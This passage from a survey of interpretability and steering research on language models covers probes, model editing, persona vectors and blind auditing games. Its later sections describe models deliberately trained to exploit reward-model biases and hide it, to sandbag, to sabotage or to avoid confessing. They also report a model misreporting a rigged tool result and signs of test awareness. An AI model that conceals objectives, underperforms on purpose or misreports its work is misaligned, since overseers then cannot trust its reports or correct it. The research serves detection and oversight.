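Nearly all of the push changes things unrelated to refusal, and some of those changes may damage the reply. The detector built from averages had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction, so a push of 25 along it would move the activation 1.5 units away from refusal. Turning the word-based direction 15 degrees towards refusal raises its cosine to about 0.37, so a push of 8 is enough.

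This arithmetic describes movement in activation space, and the model's behaviour may not follow it. At constant strength, a 90-degree rotation should have produced far more refusals than no rotation, because it directs nearly the whole push towards refusal. In the test on 20 invented names, the refusal rate was 80% with the 90-degree rotation and 85% without rotation.

A second proposed cause is that error signals share directions with useful computation. Liu's directions for three kinds of error overlapped heavily. Only about 12% of the overthinking direction, measured by squared length, was separate from what they had in common, compared with 99.9% of the refusal direction. Erasing the overthinking direction corrected 131 answers and disrupted 177, whereas erasing random directions made little difference on average. Correct answers apparently depend on something along the overthinking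 direction. The direction may overlap with the computation behind correct answers or be part of it, and Liu notes that the experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities.

Later layers may also undo an edit. Gemma 2 9B suppressed the steering that Galeone and colleagues applied instead of amplifying it. Liu cites a 2026 study by McKenzie and colleagues that identified circuits in language models that counteract steering. Basu and colleagues offered the same explanation for their failed feature edits. This explanation has less direct evidence than the first two, because a failed edit looks much the same whether later layers cancelled it or never used the information.

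Liu's results suggest that timing is another cause. At the end of the question, before the model had written anything, a probe for overthinking was right 54.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The signal became clearer only as the model reasoned. A reading taken after the mistake can justify withholding the answer or trying again, but it is too late to steer the reasoning that went wrong.

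Another, more basic problem with using one fixed direction is that a push towards "correct" doesn't specify whether the patient has pneumonia or heart failure. A fixed direction suits refusal because most refusals are alike. KAPPA avoids this problem because its probe picks an option for each question. Liu trained a small network that also adapts its edit to each activation. It was the only edit to show a statistically significant gain, with 140 corrections and 104 disruptions. Liu ran that test once, on one model, so the result is promising but doesn't yet show that the edit is dependable.

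### Predicting whether steering will work

Galeone and colleagues found that the cosine between the detection and control directions doesn't predict steerability, so developers can't use it to tell in advance whether an edit might work. The detector they built from activations for output format was almost perpendicular to the direction that controlled the format, but steering along the control direction worked perfectly. For invented names, they had two excellent detectors that were nearly perpendicular to each other, so it isn't clear which one the cosine should be computed from. Llama 3.2 1B also had a low cosine, 0.20, yet it refused every question about an invented name without any steering.

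The researchers found cosines between 0.12 and 0.20 in all four models they compared, and they regard this as a stable property of language models. A simpler possible explanation is the overlap between their word lists. "I" has a positive weight in both directions and "The" a negative one, while "It" is positive in one direction and negative in the other. If the words' output vectors were equally long and perpendicular to one another, this overlap alone would give a cosine of about 0.11. Real word vectors don't meet those conditions exactly, but the agreement between models may come partly from using the same words.

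Galeone and colleagues suggest checking instead whether the direction that controls a behaviour also detects it. As a detector, the format direction had an AUROC close to 1, while the refusal direction had about 0.7 for invented names. The evidence covers only two behaviours, so this is more a hypothesis than a tested rule.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, had broader evidence for another measure. They used 38 datasets about personality, truthfulness and safety, and six models with 3 to 14 billion weights. For each dataset they compared the distance between two groups of activations with the spread inside the groups:

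signal-to-noise ratio = ‖μ‖² / (V₁ + V₂)

Here μ is the difference between the two averages, and V₁ and V₂ are the total variances of the groups. The ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76, so it accounted for a little over half of the variation. In artificial data where the researchers knew the true direction, their estimate of it was more accurate when the ratio was higher, which may be why steering works better in those cases.

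This ratio takes little compute to calculate once you have the activations, so it is a sensible first check. But Bhattarai and Alhanai measured steerability as how quickly the model's preference between two listed answers shifts as the push gets stronger. They didn't test whether the model's writing stayed fluent or its other answers stayed right, so a behaviour that is easy to steer by their measure could still be hard to correct without causing other errors.

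### Steering against prompting

Even where steering works, a written instruction may work better. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested prompting, further training and a range of steering methods on two Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights. The models had to follow ordinary instructions while bringing in a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. For each test, the researchers sampled 500 concepts, and another language model scored the replies from 0 to 2 for use of the concept, for following the instruction, and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three:

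overall = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A reply with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, and a single zero makes the overall score 0. This prevents a method from scoring well by filling an incoherent reply with mentions of the bridge.

Prompting was the best method for adding the concepts to replies, followed by further training. Directions built from differences between averages were among the best methods for detecting the concepts but not for adding them. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were not competitive at either task. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the comparison was partly unfair to SAEs. When they used labelled data to choose and name the features, SAE steering came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a form of further training that takes less compute. That improves the case for SAEs, but prompting did better than LoRA in the original benchmark.

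Bhalla and colleagues also found that prompting did better than editing. They tried to make four models write about simple topics such as coffee, chess and snow, using prompts open-ended enough to easily allow these topics. Success varied between features and models, and stronger edits often made the text less coherent.

These benchmarks favour prompting in one respect, because an instruction can name the desired topic. To correct a wrong answer that way, someone would have to write "choose option C" into the prompt, which requires already knowing the answer. Liu's ten changes to the prompt did no better than steering. Sampling several answers worked because the model often produced the right one, but it wouldn't help with a confident error that the model repeats in every sample. Editing the activations might also help when a user is trying to override the prompt, but the comparisons by Wu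 and Bhalla and their colleagues mostly tested cooperative tasks.

### Small models and large ones

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 15 billion weights, and ChainSearch used one with 3 million. The main exception is Arditi and colleagues' work on refusal, which is about turning a behavior on or off. Larger models might represent errors more cleanly, or edits might affect them less. KAPPA raised Qwen3 14B's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 71.6% to 77.7%, but Gemma 2 9B suppressed an edit that had worked on the 2B version. These two results come from different tasks, so they can't establish a trend with model size.

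A direction found in one model does not reliably steer another. Sadeghi and Becker translated directions between their three models using a mapping fitted on neutral text. The translated probes kept 81 to 91% of their advantage over guessing, while the translated steering directions kept 44 to 93% of their effect. Part of the loss may come from the mapping. The best steering strength, α, also varied between models in Galeone and colleagues' experiments. It was 15 for Gemma 2 2B, 5 for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 1 in absolute value for Llama 3.2 1B. When α was too high, Gemma wrote "Paris" repeatedly.

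## Training experiments: using a reading to change the model itself

A developer has to apply steering to every message because it doesn't change the model's weights. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, does change them, and it can make many small adjustments rather than one fixed change. So a reading that fails to correct replies while a model runs might still help a developer choose training examples, keep a fault out of the weights or decide which replies to reward.

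Orgad and colleagues propose testing whether methods like these beat prompting and ordinary fine-tuning, work across different settings and random seeds, and leave the model's other abilities intact.

### Editing stored facts

Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to change single facts in a model by first finding where it stored them. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 92%, and random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle" cuts this to 0.1%. The researchers then put back the original activations at one token and a few neighbouring layers, and measure how much of the probability returns:

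tracing effect = p(Seattle, with noise and one part restored) − p(Seattle, with noise)

On average the effect was strongest in the early and middle layers, so Meng and colleagues changed a weight matrix in a feed-forward block there. Their method, ROME, changed the chosen fact and damaged similar facts less than rival methods did. Ordinary fine-tuning also made GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, give the new answer every time, but the model then got nearly 90% of questions about similar subjects wrong. For example, a model taught that Paris is in Italy might then place Marseille there too.

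Hase and colleagues tested whether finding a fact tells you where to edit it, as this seemed to show. They edited 652 facts that GPT-J knew, each at nine different layers. Edits worked no better where tracing had found more of the fact. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

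Those percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But edits that work at almost any layer are also evidence that a fact's location is a poor guide to where to edit. All the layers add to the same residual stream, so an edit may be able to override a fact without changing the place that stores it. Hase and colleagues found much the same with other models, editing methods and measures of success.

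Fine-tuning also works better than earlier comparisons suggested. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) noticed that those comparisons had trained the model on one fact until it was memorised before moving on to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Going through all 1,000 facts repeatedly, as in normal training, raised one method's success from 75.3% to 99.7% on Llama 3 8B and from 41.1% to 100% on Mistral 7B. Training on facts in batches also did less harm to the model's other abilities. Nearly any layer could learn the facts, but the choice of layer affected those other abilities, and the researchers chose by trying each one. Their final method beat the best specialised editors by 33.72% on average. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) had already reported substantial weaknesses in those editors on realistic questions.

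### Persona vectors

Persona vectors are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits, such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate (state invented things as fact). Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced them in 2025 in work with Anthropic. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the procedure, which needs only a plain-language description of the trait. A language model turns the description into pairs of instructions, one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it. The model under study answers the same questions under both instructions, and the vector is the difference between its average activations under each.

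A developer can use the vector to screen training data. For each example, the developer measures how much further its reply lies along the vector than the model's own reply to the same prompt, then reviews or removes the examples with the largest differences. Anthropic reported that this caught some examples that a language model had read and passed.

Developers can also use the vector during fine-tuning, in a method called preventative steering, by adding the vector for an unwanted trait to the model's activations. Suppose the training data would normally move the activations 5 units towards sycophancy. If the developer adds those 5 units, the model already fits that aspect of the data, so fitting it requires little change to the weights in that direction. When the developer removes the vector at release, the model should be about as sycophantic as it was before fine-tuning.

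Chen and Arditi tested this in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (2025) by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,000 facts about events after its original training. Training on unfamiliar facts can also make a model more likely to invent things. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%, but the model hallucinated more. When the researchers steered the fine-tuned model at run time, strongly enough to bring hallucination back to its old level, accuracy fell to 37%. With preventative steering, it was 79%. The same kind of vector therefore reduced accuracy much less when applied during training than afterwards, though accuracy was still 14 percentage points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning.

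Those results don't show whether better training data would have worked without a vector. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. Emergent misalignment is a side effect in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad reply, such as subtly harmful medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions too. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on four such datasets while trying different protections. One used a persona vector for "evil". Another mixed in 5% ordinary, harmless examples. They chose examples whose answers deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the original model did, so the selection used output probabilities but no activations.

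They also tried inoculation prompting, which tells the model to be evil during training and drops the instruction afterwards. The misalignment and incoherence figures below are averages over the four datasets. The maths figures come from a separate test in which a smaller Qwen model, starting at 66% accuracy, learned mathematics by reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers).

| Protection | Uses activations? | Cut in broad misalignment | Incoherent replies | Maths accuracy |
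|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | – | 18% | 91% |
| Persona vector | Yes | 97% | 4% | 38% |
| Selected harmless examples | No | 94% | 13% | Not tested |
| Random harmless examples | No | 87% | 18% | 91% |
| Inoculation prompt | No | 42% | 14% | 91% |

The persona vector and the selected examples prevented misalignment about equally well, given that each misalignment figure comes from single training runs. The vector kept replies more coherent, but it ruined the mathematics training. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers, so a vector that spoils them may leave it little to learn from. The vector did no such harm when the model learned from written examples. On questions in Faroese, the model trained with the vector scored 49%, compared with 42% for ordinary fine-tuning.

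Inoculation prompting needs no access to activations. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that the method had no significant effect on two tests of general knowledge and reasoning. The method did poorly in the table, but the researchers found it more effective on a 32-billion-weight model.

Preventative steering can have side effects that the usual tests miss. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged hallucination or sycophancy. Steering barely changed their scores on a general knowledge test but changed how often they complied with harmful requests. With the hallucination vector at full strength, compliance on one benchmark fell from 61% to 22% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 91% to 6% in Qwen 2.5 14B. Hallucination fell much less, to 95% and 70% respectively. The training data had weakened the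 models' refusals, so the vector may mostly have undone that damage.

That side effect was welcome, but the sycophancy vector had mixed side effects. In Qwen 2.5 14B, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on one benchmark and fell from 67% to 61% on another. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the smaller changes may be due to chance. They also steered only one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered every layer, which may be why the hallucination vector reduced hallucination so weakly.

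### Erasing a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes an unwanted concept during training instead of adding it. The developer first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way and compares its activations before and after. A standard statistical method finds the main directions of change, and a person or a language model reads the texts that most activate each one. The developer then starts the fine-tuning again, this time erasing the directions that stand for the unwanted concept:

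h becomes h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length 1 that together span the concept. Because the concept is erased during training, the model has to learn to fit the data without using it. The erasure is removed once training ends. Casademunt and colleagues reported a tenfold reduction in misaligned replies with no loss of performance on the training task.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared CAFT with several other methods in nine setups. Each training set taught a wanted trait and an unwanted one together, and the aim was to keep only the wanted one. In one set, for example, every reply was in French (wanted) and gave reckless advice about extreme sports (unwanted). On average, CAFT did worse than preventative steering and inoculation prompting, and the paper's own method did best.

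In that method, the developer first trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, only on examples of the unwanted trait. This adapter stays attached and unchanged while a second adapter learns from the mixed data, and the developer then discards the first one. The method works for the same reason as preventative steering, because the first adapter already supplies the unwanted trait during training. But the trait comes from labelled examples instead of a direction, so the method reads nothing from the activations.

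The uncertainty across the nine setups was large, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. Riché and colleagues also changed CAFT slightly, taking its directions from a model trained only on the unwanted trait. Their comparison still gives reason to doubt that erasing a concept works better than simpler ways of separating what a model should learn from what it shouldn't.

### Probe scores as rewards

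A probe can also grade a model's replies. Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire used such grades to reduce hallucination in Gemma 3 12B (*Features as Rewards*, 2026). Gemma wrote long answers to factual questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, marked which claims had support. The researchers used these labels to train two probes on Gemma's activations, one to find factual claims and one to predict whether each was a hallucination.

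When the monitor flagged a claim, the software asked Gemma in a separate conversation to keep it, retract it or correct it. Two more probes, also trained to imitate Gemini, scored the retractions and corrections. Reinforcement learning then made high-scoring replies more likely. Replies also had to be readable and on topic, as judged by Gemma itself.

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, but most of that did not come from better first drafts:

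| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model hallucinates less without help | 10 |
| Seeing its own corrections makes it more careful later in the answer | 35 |
| The corrections and retractions themselves | 13 |

The complete system also wrote 32 versions of each correction and used the probes to choose one. The original model with the monitor and inserted corrections, but without reinforcement learning, gave a reduction of about 31%. So flagging accounts for much of the benefit, and training adds to it.

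The side effects were small in most tests. The trained model made about as many factual claims as before, so it hadn't simply become vaguer, and Gemini preferred its answers 50.9% of the time. The trained model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. In rare cases, repeated corrections inside an answer made the rest of the answer degenerate.

The main results don't include ordinary fine-tuning on answers that Gemini had corrected, or reinforcement learning with Gemini's verdicts as the reward. Since the probes learned to imitate Gemini, there is little reason to expect them to be more accurate than it is, but they are much cheaper. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800 with the probes, compared with an estimated $344,000 with Gemini. The probes also graded corrections better than Gemma could in words. When each method chose among 256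 attempts by the untrained model, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's activations therefore held useful information that was missing from its written judgements.

### What automated researchers chose

In most of these studies, researchers set out to test a particular method. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) instead let AI agents choose methods for reducing ten faults in small open models. The agents proposed 1,601 methods, 24% of which steered or edited activations. The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score.

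The best method against deception closed 82% of the gap without reading any activations. The agent recorded what Gemma 2 2B answered when asked plainly, then trained the model to give the same answer under pressure, such as the offer of a tip for saying what the user wanted to hear. The agent's one idea from interpretability was to train only the attention blocks, because earlier research had located factual knowledge in the feed-forward blocks. That reasoning is doubtful, because Yang and colleagues could teach facts through almost any part of a model.

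Against sycophancy, the best method did use activations. The agent steered a copy of the model away from sycophancy and trained the original to match the copy's output probabilities. The released model therefore needed no steering. Chen and colleagues also ran restricted versions of the search, which show what each ingredient may have contributed:

| What the agents could use | Gap closed |
|---|---|
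| Ordinary fine-tuning on public data | 6.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on any permitted data | 4.5% |
| The same, plus matching a frozen copy's probabilities | 18.7% |
| Anything, including steering | 26.4% |

Most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning came without steering. Chen and colleagues credit steering with most of the remaining 8 points, but the unrestricted agents could also use other techniques, and each figure comes from one search. The result is still some of the best evidence that steering can be more useful during training than when the model is in use. For jailbreaks, the agents combined safety training with edits to the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had found.

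### Training on a reading and relying on it

The main objection to using readings in training, a warning Segerie cited, is that rewarding a model for a good reading can make the reading less trustworthy. This applies most directly to probe rewards. Preventative steering and CAFT don't reward a score, but a developer who has trained with a direction shouldn't assume it still measures the same trait afterwards.

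The usual reply is to keep some readings out of training and use them only as checks. Prasad and colleagues did this with their monitoring probes. After training, 85% of the claims the monitor flagged were real hallucinations, and it caught 56% of all hallucinations. The monitor was clearly still useful, but without the same figures for the original model, it's hard to tell whether training weakened it. They also computed the training rewards from a frozen copy of the original model, so training couldn't change the activations that the reward probes read. They warn that longer training might give a different result.

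A reserved probe is a better check if it doesn't share the training probe's mistakes. Goodfire's monitoring and reward probes were all trained on Gemini's labels, and Gemini also graded the final answers, so an error by Gemini could affect both kinds of probe and the grading. The check also weakens if the developer uses the reserved probe to choose between versions of the model, because retraining until that probe gives a good score amounts to training on it.

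Chen and colleagues handled the same problem with their benchmarks. The agents improved their methods on one set of tests, the researchers used a hidden test to choose among the best, and a separate audit then measured the result. A clinic could do something similar by using one probe to find missed emergencies for retraining and reserving another for checks. It would forgo any improvement from training the model with the second probe. It would also need doctors to label new messages after each round of training to check whether the reserved probe still works.

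## Blind audits of models with planted faults

Nobody can label a model's hidden motive the way doctors can label a missed emergency, so in an auditing game one team trains a known fault into a model. Auditors who haven't been told what the fault is then look for it with a fixed set of tools and limited time. Repeating the game with different tools shows which ones help. Black-box tools use only a model's inputs and outputs, including its written reasoning, while white-box tools use its activations or weights.

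### A model that exploits its graders

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic proposed such games in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). Their planted fault involved reward models, which score a language model's replies during reinforcement learning so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later reused the game and describe how a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 acquired the fault. The model was first trained on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, from a liking for chocolate in recipes to a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why. To win, auditors must discover that the model is exploiting what it was taught about reward models, not just notice individual biases such as the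 liking for chocolate.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the hidden objective. Interpretability helped, but according to Anthropic, the successful tools worked by leading auditors to the training data that had caused the behaviour. For a real model, such data might be extremely rare, or no particular data might be responsible.

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents that can play it repeatedly. A single agent won 13% of the time and tended to stick to its first ideas. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Anthropic had developed the agents on the same game, however, so they might do worse on a new one. The agents relied on both interpretability and a search tool for the training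 data. They could win with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on text that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained on other text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the successful SAE was mostly a complicated way to search for incriminating documents.

### Fourteen hidden behaviours

A tool that works on one planted fault may not work on others, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 faulty models from Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours include flattery, opposition to AI regulation, a preference for Russia's interests, and passing off hardcoded answers as solutions to programming problems. For each behaviour, they trained two models on conversations that demonstrated it and two on documents that described it. They then taught one model in each pair not to confess by having it imitate evasive replies, and the other by a stricter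 method that also penalised confessions.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that could always chat with the target and usually had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran 16 audits of each target with each tool, or 896 audits per tool.

| Extra tool | Type | Audits won |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
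| Target continues raw text outside the chat format, with a helper | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Target writes the user's next message, with a helper | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Auditor writes the first words of the target's reply, with a helper | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

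The helper is another model that writes many varied prompts for the tool and returns all the results. Without the helper, the three best tools were no better than ordinary chat.

Besides steering towards honesty, the white-box tools were SAEs, the logit lens, steering towards confession, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. They helped most on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had learned to be evasive only by imitating evasive replies. On these models, the auditor succeeded in an average of 46.9% of audits with the five white-box tools, compared with 40.2% with chat alone. Without honesty steering, the white-box average must have been about 51%. But with raw text continuation and a helper, the auditor succeeded in 86.6%. On models trained with penalties for confessing, the auditor's success rate was 3 to 4 percentage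 points lower with the white-box tools than with chat alone. Where those models had also learned from conversations, no tool of either type raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points.

Some cases were more favourable to white-box tools. For one model that opposed AI regulation, the auditor found the behaviour in one of 16 audits by chatting, in eight with an SAE and in 14 with an activation oracle. It found the behaviour in 15 with each of two black-box tools that had a helper.

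### Why a good tool may not help an auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced relevant evidence when tested separately but didn't help the auditor succeed, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. One reason they give is that the auditor often didn't use the tools. It never tried raw text continuation in two thirds of the audits that offered it without a helper. Another is that some tools misled the auditor. Steering models towards honesty often produced false reports of faults, which the auditor then spent its time investigating.

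The third reason is that accurate evidence does not always suggest the right hypothesis. For the model that hardcoded answers, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Someone who already suspected hardcoding would find this informative, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor might have made the connection, so part of the gap may be due to Haiku 4.5 rather than the tools. The auditor also misread black-box evidence. Test summaries described one model's growing enthusiasm quite directly, and the auditor mistook it for sycophancy.

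Every model in AuditBench has a planted fault, and the auditor gets ten guesses. The benchmark therefore measures something like sensitivity but not the false-positive rate. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know both.

### Audits that include harmless models

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) also included harmless models. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during tests, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. The red team, which prepared the models, trained five. Two underperformed on purpose, and three were harmless but had odd habits meant to confuse the auditors.

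After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They caught one sandbagging model, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. Probes for deception gave better evidence than reading transcripts or trying different prompts, and correctly flagged one sandbagging model on many tasks. But they raised false alarms on harmless models, and the auditors found the probes' scores hard to trust. In a second round the auditors could train the models, which helped them find the sandbagging model they had missed, but they still misclassified three of the five. Five models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate an error rate.

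Auditors do much better when the model hasn't been trained to hide its behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified three models that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it, and didn't accuse either of the two harmless ones.

### How natural language autoencoders work

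SAEs gave auditors long lists of features to interpret. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead describes an activation in sentences. One copy of the model under study writes the description, and another reconstructs the activation from it.

The copy that writes the description is called the verbalizer. In its prompt, the activation h takes the place of one token's starting vector, and the verbalizer responds with four or five short passages. The other copy, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one h came from. After it has read the description, a learned linear map, plus a constant, turns the vector at its last token into an estimate ĥ of the original activation. Training tries to make the average of

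‖h − ĥ‖²

as small as possible. The reconstructor learns this by ordinary regression. The verbalizer's output is a series of word choices, which can't be adjusted by small amounts, so it learns by reinforcement learning and gets a higher reward when the error is smaller. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average error of ĥ) / (average error of always guessing the mean activation)

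If guessing the mean gives an error of 1 and the reconstructor reduces it to 0.3, the fraction is 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require readable English. At first the verbalizer wrote nonsense, because it had never been given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore started by training both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, which raised the fraction to between 0.3 and 0.4. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbalizer's style close to that of the summaries. To check whether the two models were using a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

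### Natural language autoencoders in an audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on the model that exploits its graders, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor found the hidden motive in 12 to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in under 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical successful attempt, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions of the reply, and found mentions of "known reward model biases". The NLA's own training text didn't include the invented documents, but its two halves started as copies of the faulty model, which had been trained on them.

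This is clearer evidence for a white-box tool than most of AuditBench provides, although the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. The researchers also knew from earlier work which layer represented reward-model bias, an advantage that an auditor of an unfamiliar model would lack. They trained the NLA on that layer, just before the model's midpoint. NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connects them. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from activations, which they thought the old rules undervalued. The change is reasonable, but it favours tools that produce such evidence.

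The NLA gave no benefit when the auditor could search only the text from the first stage of training, because the auditor usually searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost at once. The NLA did help when the auditor also had the data from later training, because the auditor then tended to search the wrong part of the data.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had Qwen3-8B guess the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay writer, either from the original text or from NLA descriptions of its own activations. Qwen was usually more accurate with the descriptions, so the NLA brought out information that Qwen couldn't report. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. An auditor with a stronger model may therefore learn as much by having it read the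 transcript.

### The release audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs to examine Claude Opus 4.6, which had no planted fault, before releasing it. The best example is an early version that sometimes answered English questions in other languages. In one conversation it replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". The same pattern appeared in conversations that switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The descriptions led the researchers to guess that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the replies in the original language, and they later found such examples.

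In another case, Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool for a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on it. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to an output. The graph showed that the model drew more strongly on its earlier answer than on the tool's result. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model misreported the result, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

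The audit also looked for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only because it suspects a test may behave differently in real use. In one simulation, Claude learned that an engineer planned to shut it down, along with a secret it could use to blackmail him. It chose not to. In one transcript, its written reasoning showed no suspicion of a test, but the NLA produced the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

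The researchers took 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. By this measure, the model was aware on 26% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark. It was also aware in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during coding, though it never mentioned a test in writing there. The figure for ordinary conversations on Claude's website was below 1%. If just one description in 1,000 falsely referred to a test, about 5% of transcripts would be counted as aware, so the low figure for ordinary use is important evidence that the measure isn't just picking up noise.

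The measure also rose when the researchers steered the model towards thinking it was in a test, fell when they steered it away, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026) accept that something in the activations differs between tests and real use, but point out that a representation of artificial wording or benchmark formatting would respond the same way. These checks therefore don't establish that the model believes it is being tested.

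A black-box alternative is to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the NLA because a deceptive model might lie, and because the question could lead the model to notice clues it had missed the first time. But in the blackmail simulation, the NLA found less awareness of being tested than the model's own writing showed, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a reply that runs to thousands.

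### Descriptions that invent things

The details that NLAs invent are usually related to the text. For a passage about Korean royal records, for example, an NLA named a chronicle that wasn't in the passage. Anthropic can catch such errors by checking the text, but has no similar way to check a claim about the model's internal reasoning.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and that claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were true more often than claims that appeared once. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a single claim was true. They also edited descriptions and used the reconstructor to turn each edit into a steering direction. In one case, Opus 4.6 had planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit".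 When they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the description and changed related words to match, the resulting direction changed the rhyme about half the time. This shows that some of the descriptions' content corresponds to things that affect the output.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the NLAs' claims had no support in the source text or contradicted it. For a passage about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one NLA gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell instead. However, a separate model that saw only the descriptions picked the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs themselves, unsupported claims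 became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate in their Claude NLAs.

Šekrst and Geld explain how a description can be both informative and false. The reconstructor needs only enough information to identify the activation. If the verbalizer names the wrong king whenever a text concerns a certain dynasty, the reconstructor can learn what that name stands for, and training then rewards the false claim. Bazzani and Mossing also found that descriptions became less useful for two of their tests late in training, even as reconstruction kept improving.

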